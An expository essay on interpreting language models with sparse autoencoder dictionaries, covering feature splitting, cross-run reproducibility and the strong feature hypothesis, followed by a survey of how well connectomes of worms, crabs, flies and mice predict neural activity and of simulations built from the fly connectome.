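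Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, showed among other results that if a dictionary minimises this loss, no entry can be active only when another is also active. All labradors are dogs, so a "labrador" entry cannot exist alongside an entry that is active for every dog. Training may instead replace "dog" with a separate entry for each breed (feature splitting), or keep a "dog" entry that is inactive for labradors (feature absorption). In both cases, the dictionary would lack an entry that is active for every dog even if the network had a general concept of a dog, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the network had no such concept.

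Dorrell similarly explains why some dictionaries contain pairs of entries that point in opposite directions and are active unusually often. An entry's strength can never be negative, so a quantity that is active on more than half of the data needs one entry for values above a midpoint and another for values below it. Each pair may therefore correspond to a single quantity in the network.

The same mathematics sets no limit on how far features can split. A dictionary of unlimited size can minimise the loss by giving every data point its own entry. Such a dictionary would describe the training data extremely well, but it would copy the recorded activity without explaining it.

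Dorrell tested whether these rules hold in practice by checking about 14 million pairs of entries from a GPT-2 dictionary. No pair broke the rule about dogs and labradors on web text of the kind used in training, but violations appeared on French, German and computer code. One entry that responded to islands and beaches in the web text also responded to nested indentation in code, so a label based on the web text would be wrong for code.

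Dorrell's conditions apply to an idealised autoencoder, and a dictionary can meet all of them without matching the network's own features. They are most useful for avoiding hasty conclusions from splitting, absorption and opposite pairs. The training objective would produce these patterns from many kinds of data, so finding them reveals little about the language model. Designers can also change the objective. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports using a training method that reduces absorption.

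### Different runs, different entries

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers, which should not affect the final list of features if there is only one correct list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia, a small language model. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting numbers. They then matched the entries one to one and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. With 131,072 entries and a larger model, Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%.

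Additional runs only slowly reduced the share of entries found in just one dictionary. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary still did not appear in any of the others. Many of these entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would be active. A single dictionary is therefore likely to miss some interpretable features.

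Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on GPT-2 in 96 separate runs. Their results were less discouraging, although their dictionaries were smaller and they matched entries by decoder direction alone. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With longer training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8%.

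The stable entries also mattered more. Gerasimov and colleagues removed either stable or unstable entries from the reconstruction, taking out four times as many unstable ones because those were active less often. Removing the stable entries still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable entries mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. In cell-type atlases, too, the broad families are the more reproducible part.

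Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries from one run spanned much the same subspace as those from another, and they reproduced the effect with artificial data. A subspace is a flat region that may have many dimensions, and different sets of directions can span the same one. For example, a surveyor can describe every point in a field using north and east, or using north-east and north-west, although the two pairs have no direction in common.

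They do not claim that every unstable entry arises this way. When one does, the catalogue has the wrong unit, because the region is a property of the network's activity but the directions that divide it up come from the training run. Labelling each direction separately treats an arbitrary division of the region as something to be explained.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, at first seemed to find the opposite pattern. They ranked entries by how much worse the language model's predictions became when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. They traced this to a few enormous activations, which can make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a model's activity. Their autoencoders limited the number of active entries but not the strength of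 each, so each run could rebuild that direction from a different group of entries.

When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 entries recurred in the affected models, compared with only 44% to 68% of entries across whole dictionaries. The instability of the most important entries was therefore largely a side effect of the method, though runs still disagreed about many of the other entries. The dominant direction had also made the dictionaries look better than they were. One dictionary accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

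Some ways of training give far more reproducible lists. Gerasimov and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of entries were unstable when training included a penalty on strength, like the one in the loss above. At a similar number of active entries, these dictionaries accounted for 83% of the variance, against 89% for the kind used in their main experiment, so researchers can get more agreement by accepting a less accurate reconstruction. Agreement alone doesn't show that the network uses the listed features, since a method with a strong bias would give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement is still a useful check, because entries trained on a network with random weights can get convincing labels but seldom recur.

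Rewording a text can also change which entries are active. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an entry active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare entries in GPT-2 dictionaries, the chance fell from about 65% to 50% when the researchers let 128 entries be active at a time instead of 32. The size of the dictionary made almost no difference. Some of these entries may respond to wording and should switch off when it changes, but the entries most likely to switch off had barely ranked high enough to be active. A list of the entries active on one sentence is therefore an unreliable account of how the model represents the sentence's meaning.

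### The case for a fixed list

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the best defence so far of the idea that there is a fixed list of features to find. They argue that if a model builds its vectors from atomic features, a small dictionary should recover the most common ones and a larger dictionary should add rarer ones. Dictionaries of different sizes would then differ in many entries, but most entries in the smaller ones should also appear in the larger ones.

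Researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in the dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With a standard statistical method that does not look for sparse descriptions, different collections mostly produced no shared features. In some cases, a general feature became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then returned at the largest sizes alongside more specific ones. Its return would be surprising if larger dictionaries only split features into smaller pieces.

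Peng and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the atomic features are the only efficient description. No other dictionary that rebuilds every vector exactly uses fewer active entries per text, and one with fewer entries in total would sometimes need at least twice as many active at once.

The theorem assumes that the strengths of features vary independently and that every combination of features occurs. The nine coloured shapes don't meet the first assumption, because every blue square in the example is blue and square in the same proportion. That is why listing pairs can reduce the number of active entries from two to one. If the two strengths varied independently, the vectors for blue squares would spread out over a flat region instead of lying along one line, and a single direction could no longer rebuild them all. Text may not meet both assumptions either, though Peng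 and colleagues have a further result for features that nest, like dogs and labradors.

The theorem assumes that atomic features exist, so it can't prove that they do, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments are better evidence, although they concern vectors for whole texts and not the layers inside a chatbot. These experiments and the stable half of Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries make it hard to dismiss the common features as accidents of training. The rarer entries are much more doubtful, which is a problem for anyone who needs the list to be complete.

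### Would a complete list describe the model?

Paulo and Belrose credit Lewis Smith with observing that anyone who plans to list every feature assumes there is a single, objective way to divide a network into features. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that a complete catalogue would fully describe a model only if two further claims were true: every variable the network uses is a direction in its activity, and each direction has one meaning that a person could understand in isolation. Smith calls these two claims together the strong feature hypothesis.

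Smith accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many variables as directions, and the evidence for it is good. Researchers have found many such directions and used them to change what models write. But it doesn't follow that networks represent all variables this way, because the directions that are easiest to find and label may not be typical.

Even a single meaning is hard to define. "Dog" could be one concept or a bundle of breeds, and "greyhound" could be its own concept or a dog with certain properties. The experiments on dictionary size support this, since the number of entries for a topic depends partly on how large the researchers make the dictionary.

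A variable can also have an exact job without representing anything in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times uses a counter to stop after the tenth. The counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, and only someone who understood the procedure would recognise it. If a language model had a counter like this, the texts that activated it most might have nothing obvious in common, and the standard way of labelling entries would then fail.

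This objection applies more to labels than to dictionaries, because a dictionary could contain the counter's direction even if nobody could name it. It is also unclear how often the problem arises. Smith believes that researchers have found features for the nth item in a list, but a reader can work out an item's position from the text. Smith considers hidden counters plausible but does not claim to have found one.

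Smith next objects, adapting an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, Smith found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Judging only by the texts that activated them most strongly, these features seemed to have a narrower role. Similarly, acetylcholine in the brain has no single correct label because it excites some neurons and inhibits others. A defender of catalogues could add each feature's uses to its entry, but finding those uses requires studying the circuits that the feature belongs to.

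Smith uses chess to argue against the claim that every variable is a direction. A network might look up a stored rule about how knights move, or it might have many separate habits that together produce legal knight moves, with no internal state that represents the rule. Smith takes this distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge from another philosopher, Daniel Dennett. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, chooses its moves partly by searching through possible continuations. When a long search leads it to choose one move over another, something inside the program must record the choice, but the reason may not be stored anywhere.

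The example is weaker evidence about language models than about AlphaZero, whose search is an explicit procedure built around its network. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of that kind in a language model's weights. But the argument requires only that tacit knowledge be possible. Elhage and colleagues hoped to show that a model was safe by making claims about all of its features. If a model could pursue a goal through many small dispositions, as an animal spreads its genes without representing that aim, a complete list of features might contain no trace of the goal. A partial list could still reveal dangerous features that are explicit, but it could not rule out other dangers.

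An entry can also show what a network responds to without explaining the response. A feature for Arabic shows that the network detects Arabic text, but not whether it does so from the alphabet or the grammar. *Qwen-Scope* describes a model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers ranked the features by activity, found a strongly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it, after which the Chinese disappeared. The inventory helped them find and fix the fault, but it did not explain why an English prompt had activated that feature.

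Smith compares the urge to keep adding entries with the plight of Funes, the hero of Jorge Luis Borges's story *Funes the Memorious*. Funes has a perfect memory and gives every number its own name, such as "Olimar" or "the Whale". He can't grasp the narrator's objection that this is the opposite of a number system. Unlike a list of names, however long, ten digits and a rule about their positions let people write any number, including one nobody has written before, and see which of two numbers is larger.

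A dictionary of coloured shapes has the same defect if it has an entry for each combination of colour and shape. It may label a blue square correctly every time, but it doesn't show that blue squares and blue circles share a colour. Adding entries can therefore make a description more accurate but less explanatory. Such a dictionary also doesn't help predict the network's response to a combination missing from the dictionary's training data, whereas separate entries for colour and shape would.

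Listing features can be useful despite these problems, and Smith was still doing it. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, which is sensible advice for anyone who can check the result. A list may also be a necessary first step, because researchers need some candidate variables before they can work out how one affects another. Gemma Scope 2 includes tools for studying these effects, called transcoders. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder predicts the output of a block of neurons from the block's input. Researchers can then estimate how much an entry in one layer contributes to an entry in a later one, and begin to draw something like a wiring diagram.

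## Wiring diagrams compared with recorded brain activity

In 1986 researchers in Cambridge published a wiring diagram of a whole nervous system, showing the connections among the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. It took a decade of work, in which people traced neurons across printed electron microscope images with felt-tip pens (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026, in the review *Connectomes*).

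Every worm has the same neurons, and each neuron has a name, such as AVAL or RID, so a researcher can record from a neuron in one worm and look up its connections in a diagram made from another. This makes the worm unusually well suited to testing how much of brain activity wiring explains.

### What the diagram leaves out

A connectome does not directly show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell, or how strongly. Kyllmann and Keesey treat the synapse count as only a rough measure of strength, because the effect also depends on how readily the sending cell releases its neurotransmitter and on the receiving cell's receptors. Software can often identify the neurotransmitter from the synapse's appearance, but the same neurotransmitter can excite one cell and inhibit another, as glutamate does in the fly.

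*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the worm in which even gene data are misleading. A neuron called AFD excites its partner AIY by releasing a neuropeptide, a short chain of amino acids that acts as a signal, although AFD also has the molecular machinery to inhibit AIY with glutamate.

Neuropeptides can also drift through the tissue and act on cells that don't touch the cell that released them, and an electron microscope can't show where they go. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 neuropeptide receptors in the worm, with 461 known pairings between them. Some of these signals produce a response within seconds, although researchers used to think of them as slow background adjustments.

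A wiring diagram also omits how each neuron responds to input and whether its activity always relates to behaviour in the same way. Given the same input, one neuron may fire steadily and another in bursts, depending on their ion channels. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded the worm's brain activity and behaviour together and found neurons whose relation to behaviour changed with the animal's state.

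### Which synapses matter

A worm speeds up when touched on the tail and backs away when touched on the head. In the 1980s researchers worked out the circuit for these responses by killing neurons with a laser and testing which ones the worm needed. They used the wiring diagram to choose which neurons to test, and their work became a model for studies of feeding, egg-laying and the response to smells.

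The diagram was much less useful for predicting which connections would matter. The touch sensors in the tail make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes, PVC, is essential for the response, and it receives two of the chemical synapses, along with two gap junctions (channels that pass current directly between cells). In the head, two of the sensors' 58 synapses form the essential link. Ranking the sensors' partners by number of synapses would have put the wrong cells first.

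By 2013 researchers had found a role in behaviour for more than 60% of the worm's neuron types, but they still didn't know what most of the connections did. Killing a cell can show that it affects a behaviour, but not which of its many connections carried the signal or why the others are there.

Some of the other connections may serve a different behaviour. The sensory neuron ADL responds to a pheromone that worms release. Its chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while its gap junctions with a neuron called RMG encourage worms to gather. The diagram includes both routes but doesn't show which one the worm will use. A neuropeptide receptor on RMG can shut down the gathering circuit and leave the chemical synapses working.

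### One circuit in the crab, several rhythms

Chemicals that adjust neurons and synapses in this way are called neuromodulators. Biologists have studied them most closely in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 27 neurons that moves the stomach. They worked out the ganglion's connections decades ago by recording from the cells, so their wiring diagram shows whether each synapse excites or inhibits, as well as where it is.

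The ganglion produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm runs continuously and has three phases, with different neurons firing in each. The gastric mill rhythm, which drives the teeth inside the stomach, is intermittent. The neurons for both rhythms are densely interconnected, and many of them switch from one rhythm to the other, so the rhythms don't have separate circuits.

Neuromodulators determine much of which rhythm the circuit produces. They act on every neuron and synapse in the ganglion. One may strengthen a silent synapse or make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. The same 27 cells with the same connections can therefore speed up, change their firing order, or stop. Someone with only the wiring diagram could list some of the rhythms the circuit might produce but could not say which one it was producing.

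Two neurons are enough to cause this difficulty. In one experiment, researchers took two cells from the ganglion that are not normally connected and linked them through a computer, which injected current into each as if the other were inhibiting it. The cells took turns firing. The researchers could greatly change the length of each turn by adjusting the artificial synapses, or by adjusting a single current within the neurons and leaving the synapses unchanged.

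### Twenty million versions of a small circuit

If different adjustments can have the same effect, two animals might produce the same rhythm with differently tuned parts. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tested this by simulation in 2004. They reduced the pyloric circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. Each neuron came in five or six versions with different mixtures of ion channels, and each synapse could have one of five or six strengths. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

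About a fifth of the circuits produced something like the pyloric rhythm. Roughly 450,000, or 2% of the total, also matched recordings from real lobsters on every measure the researchers used, including the length of the cycle and the timing of each neuron's bursts. These matching circuits differed widely. A synapse could be weak in one and strong in another, and the neurons could have very different channels, yet the rhythms were almost indistinguishable.

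This makes it hard to infer a circuit's function from measurements of its parts taken one at a time, because a strong synapse may be essential in one animal and make little difference in another, depending on the rest of the circuit. Averages can also mislead. As a simplified example, suppose a circuit works only when two of its settings multiply to 9. One animal might have settings of 1 and 9, and another 9 and 1. Both circuits work, but their average settings are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so an atlas that listed the average for each cell type would describe a circuit that fails.

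The settings of the parts matter a great deal, since 98% of the simulated combinations failed to match a real animal even though all 20 million circuits had the same wiring diagram. But researchers have to know the settings together and in the same animal, and they can rarely get such data from brains.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues accept that a neuron's inputs and outputs define its function, but argue that anatomy doesn't fully reveal either. Recordings of spontaneous activity don't supply the missing information, since two neurons may be active together only because a third drives them both. The team therefore activated one neuron at a time and watched how the others responded.

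Researchers bred worms whose neurons contained a light-sensitive protein system, an indicator that glows when a cell is active, and coloured markers that identify each cell. A tightly focused laser switched on one neuron at a time for a fraction of a second, with a new target every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes per worm, while a microscope filmed activity throughout the head. The worms were awake but held still. The 113 worms yielded measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

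In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron changed the activity of the other reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Randi and colleagues call such pairs functionally connected, whatever route the signal took. Many of the other 94% also failed a separate test for the absence of a connection, so they cannot be counted as unconnected. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

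Pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than pairs without one, and the likelihood fell as the shortest wiring path between two neurons grew longer. But a large share of the directly wired pairs met the test's criterion for having no functional connection.

Signals also travel by indirect routes, so a fair comparison has to add up all the paths between two neurons. Randi and colleagues did this with a simulation of the worm's brain that took the strength of each connection from synapse counts and its sign from gene data. Pairs that should have responded strongly according to the simulation did tend to respond more than the rest. To judge the overall fit, the researchers used a standard score:

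R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than predicting the average scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, even after the researchers rescaled its predictions to fit the measurements as well as possible.

Wrong strengths and signs could explain this result, so the researchers next used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best matched the recordings, allowing connections only where the diagram had them. The match improved but was still poor. They then repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and some other chemicals outside synapses. The wiring diagram matched these worms' brain activity better than that of normal worms, but still not well.

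The wiring diagram misses some of the signals sent by the neuron RID. RID has few outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would barely affect the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but the responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. These neurons also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. A broader search found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses. Signals between them were about as fast as those between other connected pairs.

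Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the simulation did somewhat better, and the measured responses did best.

The added proteins had slowed the worms to an average of 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their signalling may differ too. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing that might be wrong. Neither problem easily explains the RID result, though, because it comes from comparing two groups of worms with the same added proteins and doesn't depend on the simulation's details.

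### Where wiring and signalling agree

A wiring diagram that can't predict individual responses might still show how the brain divides into larger units. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, tested this on the same 188 head neurons. They ran a program that sorts neurons into communities by their patterns of connection, once on the wiring and once on the measured signals.

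The wiring network divided into 20 communities and the recorded activity into 6, and the two groupings overlapped little. They scored about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance. Requiring the same number of communities in both networks lowered the score almost to 0.

The wiring diagram did match the recorded signals for one community of neurons, those of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. This community has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system, and nearly all of its neurons also grouped together by their signals. The Simons Foundation (2022) reports that this part of the worm has less signalling outside synapses, which may be another reason for the match. But pharyngeal neurons affected the rest of the brain much more than their isolation in the diagram would suggest.

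Dvali and colleagues also compared the hubs, or best-connected neurons, in the wiring and functional networks. Only two neurons, AVEL and AVER, which help drive the worm backwards, belonged to the core group of hubs in both. A neuron's number of wired partners was only weakly correlated with its number of functional partners (a correlation of 0.22). Uneven data may explain part of the mismatch, because neurons that the team had measured more often tended to have more functional connections, but the researchers found that this could not account for the hubs. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a 2026 analysis, likewise found that groups of neurons that synchronise in a simulation based on the wiring differ from the measured signalling communities.

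Another analysis by members of the same Princeton group nearly reverses this conclusion. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* models each neuron's next state as a weighted sum of the current states of its wired partners, plus noise. The researchers fitted the weights to part of the stimulation data, then used the model to predict responses in worms left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was 92% as high as the correlation between measurements from different sets of worms. For example, if measurements from two sets of worms had a correlation of 0.50, the model's predictions would have a correlation of 0.46 with the measured responses.

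The model also predicted responses between neurons with no direct connection, by passing signals along chains of wired cells. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the diagram but kept the number of connections the same, and did not improve when they allowed connections that the diagram lacks. The drop after shuffling is strong evidence that the worm's wiring shapes its neural activity.

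But the model's weights came from recordings, so nobody could have built it from the connectome alone, in 1986 or later. Its success also doesn't rule out signals outside synapses, because a chain of wired neurons in the model may imitate the effect of a neuropeptide that took a shorter route. In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, says that such signalling may be very important for individual connections even if it makes up little of the total. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist outside the team, objects that although the model has found causal routes through the diagram, people don't yet know what they are.

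### Functions predicted from fly wiring

The best cases of researchers inferring a neuron's function from its connections come from fruit flies. One case involves T4 and T5, neurons in the fly's visual system that respond to movement in one direction. According to *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, a partial wiring diagram, reconstructed from a small piece of tissue, showed that different types of neuron contact these cells at different positions along their branches. This arrangement could detect direction if one input were slower than another, so that the two signals arrived together only when an object moved in that direction. The discovery led to a decade of experiments on how the cells work.

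Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, predicted a function that nobody had measured. Dm3 neurons had seemed to run across the fly's optic lobe in no particular order. Their connections divide them into three types, each aligned with a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid of lenses. Seung used the connections to infer which patch of the visual field each type samples, and concluded that these cells and three partner types signal the orientation of lines and edges. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction.

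The review describes another case in which the logic is easy to follow. Two groups of visual neurons, LC10a and LC10c, carry information about objects the size of a fly. One type of connecting neuron takes input from LC10a and inhibits LC10c, and a second type does the reverse. Each group therefore suppresses the other when it is active, like a switch with two positions. The connecting neurons also link to cells that affect aggression, so researchers predicted that an aggressive state would work through the switch. They made flies aggressive by stimulating neurons with light and found that the behaviour did depend on the switch.

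Other predictions were less specific. Eight neurons that carry signals up from the fly's nerve cord contact the giant fibre, a large neuron that triggers escape. Researchers inferred from this that the eight cells adjust the escape response, but they needed staining to learn that the cells release an excitatory chemical, and stimulation to confirm that they make the giant fibre easier to activate.

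Sometimes the recordings come before the wiring diagram. Recordings and stimulation showed that a neuron called DNa02 drives sharp turns as a fly walks. The connectome then helped explain why, since DNa02 connects directly to many motor neurons and receives input from cells that represent the direction the fly is trying to go.

The fly predictions were easier than the worm ones, so their success is compatible with the worm results. The fly researchers picked circuits whose layout suggested an answer, often near the eyes or muscles, where decades of work had established what the inputs and outputs do. They predicted what a few cell types respond to or influence, whereas Randi and colleagues tested whether wiring predicts the size of the response in every pair of neurons they could measure. A review of successful predictions can't give a success rate, because researchers seldom publish guesses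 that fail. The Transmitter notes that some cells in the fly's visual system respond differently from what their wiring suggests.

### Wiring and recordings from the same mouse

Most studies that compare wiring with activity take the wiring from one animal and the activity from others. The American MICrONS consortium took both from the same mouse for a dataset published in April 2025. It recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same cubic millimetre of tissue. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses.

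Neurons that responded to similar things were more likely to connect, even between different layers and areas of the cortex. This may partly have been because similar neurons lie close together, so the researchers compared connected neurons with others whose fibres passed nearby without forming a synapse. The connected neurons still responded more similarly. The researchers also used a model of the recordings to separate the pattern a neuron responds to from the place in the visual field where it responds to it. After they accounted for how close the fibres were, only similarity in the pattern helped predict which neurons connected.

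Neurons that respond alike tend to be connected, a pattern that neither wiring diagrams nor activity recordings could have revealed alone. This statistical tendency can't be used to determine what a given neuron does, and it doesn't establish the direction of cause. Neurons may respond alike because they are connected, or they may have become connected because they were often active together.

Extending the method to a whole mouse brain will take a long time. The MICrONS tissue is about one five-hundredth of the brain, and Kyllmann and Keesey cite an estimate that images of the whole brain would fill roughly a million laptops.

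### The male fly

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) describes the largest connectome of a complete central nervous system so far, that of a male fruit fly. The connectome covers about 166,700 neurons in 11,710 types. The brain and nerve cord come from one animal with the neck intact, so a researcher can trace a path from the eyes to the leg muscles. The work took 44 years of human labour in addition to what software did, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from one of the laboratories involved. AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) reports on another adult fly connectome, released in June.

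Researchers could compare the male and female diagrams to look for wiring that might explain why the sexes behave differently. Just under 5% of neurons in the male brain are absent from the female brain or have a different form there. Because those neurons connect to many others, 12% of neurons in the male brain are wired at least somewhat differently. The differences are concentrated in regions that help select behaviour, whereas the neurons that sense the world and move the body are mostly the same in both sexes.

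That finding helps researchers decide where to look. It suggests that male and female flies receive much the same information about another fly but handle it differently, which nobody could have established by studying a few cells at a time. But explaining courtship still requires showing what the rerouted signals do. Unpublished data from worms also give reason for doubt. Eviatar Yemini, a neurobiologist, told The Transmitter that in these data, the differences in wiring between males and hermaphrodites don't match the differences in their brain activity.

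Researchers can also check the catalogue itself by comparing several flies. Most cell types recur from one fly to another, but according to Kyllmann and Keesey, researchers looking in the female brain could not reliably find about a third of the types from an earlier partial map.

### "Necessary but not sufficient"

Kyllmann and Keesey conclude that connectomes are necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system, which is the usual view among neuroscientists. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a 2011 study of the worm, said more tentatively that wiring diagrams are likely to be necessary and perhaps not sufficient.

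There is strong evidence that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to explain how a neural circuit works. The crab's neurons can produce different rhythms with the same connections, and after forty years with the worm's wiring diagram, no one has been able to calculate its neural activity from the diagram alone.

Artificial networks suggest that adding the missing data to a connectome would not be enough to explain how a brain works. A language model's weights supply what a connectome lacks, and they are enough to predict the model's activity exactly. Researchers still train sparse autoencoders on these models because they can't tell from the weights what the activity means. Likewise, a connectome with every gap filled would let people run a copy of the brain, but they might understand the copy no better than they understand the original.

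For some purposes, a complete connectome is helpful but not necessary. In Randi and colleagues' study, the best predictions of the worm's spontaneous activity used measured responses and no wiring data. Physiologists had worked out much of how flies detect motion, and how DNa02 steers, before they had a full wiring diagram.

The case that a wiring diagram is necessary is stronger when the aim is to explain a mechanism, because a mechanism includes the way its parts are organised. Even then, researchers may not need to map every synapse. Those who studied the circuit that controls the crab's stomach found its connections with electrodes, and they understood a good deal about its rhythms without an electron microscope map of the whole ganglion. They did need a reliable account of which neurons in the circuit affect which others.

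In larger brains, a connectome may be the only practical way to get such an account. The female fly brain mapped by FlyWire, an online mapping project, has 139,255 neurons, and so about 19 billion possible pairs of sender and receiver. Randi and colleagues used 113 worms to measure 23,433 pairs. The fly map has a little over 50 million synapses, so well under 1% of the pairs can have a direct connection, and the diagram lists which ones. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a proposal to start from this list and estimate an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. Researchers would stimulate neurons in living flies, record the effects, and use the wiring to decide which causes are plausible and which experiments would be most informative.

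## Simulations built from wiring diagrams

One way to estimate an effectome with fewer animal experiments is to build a computer simulation from the connectome, stimulate the simulated neurons, and check only the most interesting results in real animals. But the wiring diagram lacks some of the information the simulation needs, so its builders have to fill the gaps with assumptions, measurements from other experiments, or values adjusted until the model performs as they want.

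### From synapse counts to a running model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the fly's central brain and adjusted only one value. The model has 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire connectome, and all of them follow the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron has a voltage, v, which rests at −52 millivolts. Input from other neurons pushes v up or down, and v leaks back towards rest when the input stops. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a brief pulse called a spike, and v returns to −52. Two equations describe what happens between spikes:

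dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here V_rest is the resting voltage and g is the neuron's recent input. The first equation moves v towards a level g above rest, and the second makes g fade. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5, so the input fades faster than the voltage can follow. When a neuron fires, it changes the g of each neuron it connects to by

w = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

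with +1 if the firing neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory.

Suppose an excitatory neuron makes 100 synapses onto another neuron, which is at rest. A single spike adds 27.5 millivolts to g, but g fades so quickly that v rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, less than the 7 needed for the neuron to fire. A second spike 10 milliseconds later pushes v over the threshold, unless an inhibitory neuron fires at about the same time.

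Of the three terms in w, only the number of synapses comes directly from the connectome. The researchers inferred the sign using software that predicts each neuron's neurotransmitter from the microscope images, and they assumed that GABA and glutamate always inhibit. They took the voltages and times from earlier work. The one value they fitted, 0.275, sets the strength of every synapse. They chose it so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron used in feeding, at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. The model leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides and the shapes of neurons, and every neuron stays silent until something excites it.

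The worm gave little reason for optimism about such a model, since Randi and colleagues' similar simulation had done worse than guessing the average.

### Feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. In the model, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every run. After the researchers randomly shuffled the connection weights, the same stimulation activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs.

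Shiu and colleagues then stimulated and silenced the model's neurons one at a time. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight could activate MN9. Flies need five of the ten to respond normally to sugar. Silencing three of those five in the model cut MN9's firing by more than 20%.

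In a larger test, the researchers bred flies in which light would activate a chosen cell type, covering 106 types in all. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. So did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but answering "no" every time would have been right about 92, because most types don't have this effect. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct when only 14 of the 106 types had this effect.

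In the model, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppressed MN9, though not fully when the sugar signal was strong. This contradicted an earlier suggestion that these neurons attract flies to low levels of salt. When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons in living flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but a strong solution still triggered the response. Neurons that detect bitter tastes blocked the response to both solutions, as the model had predicted.

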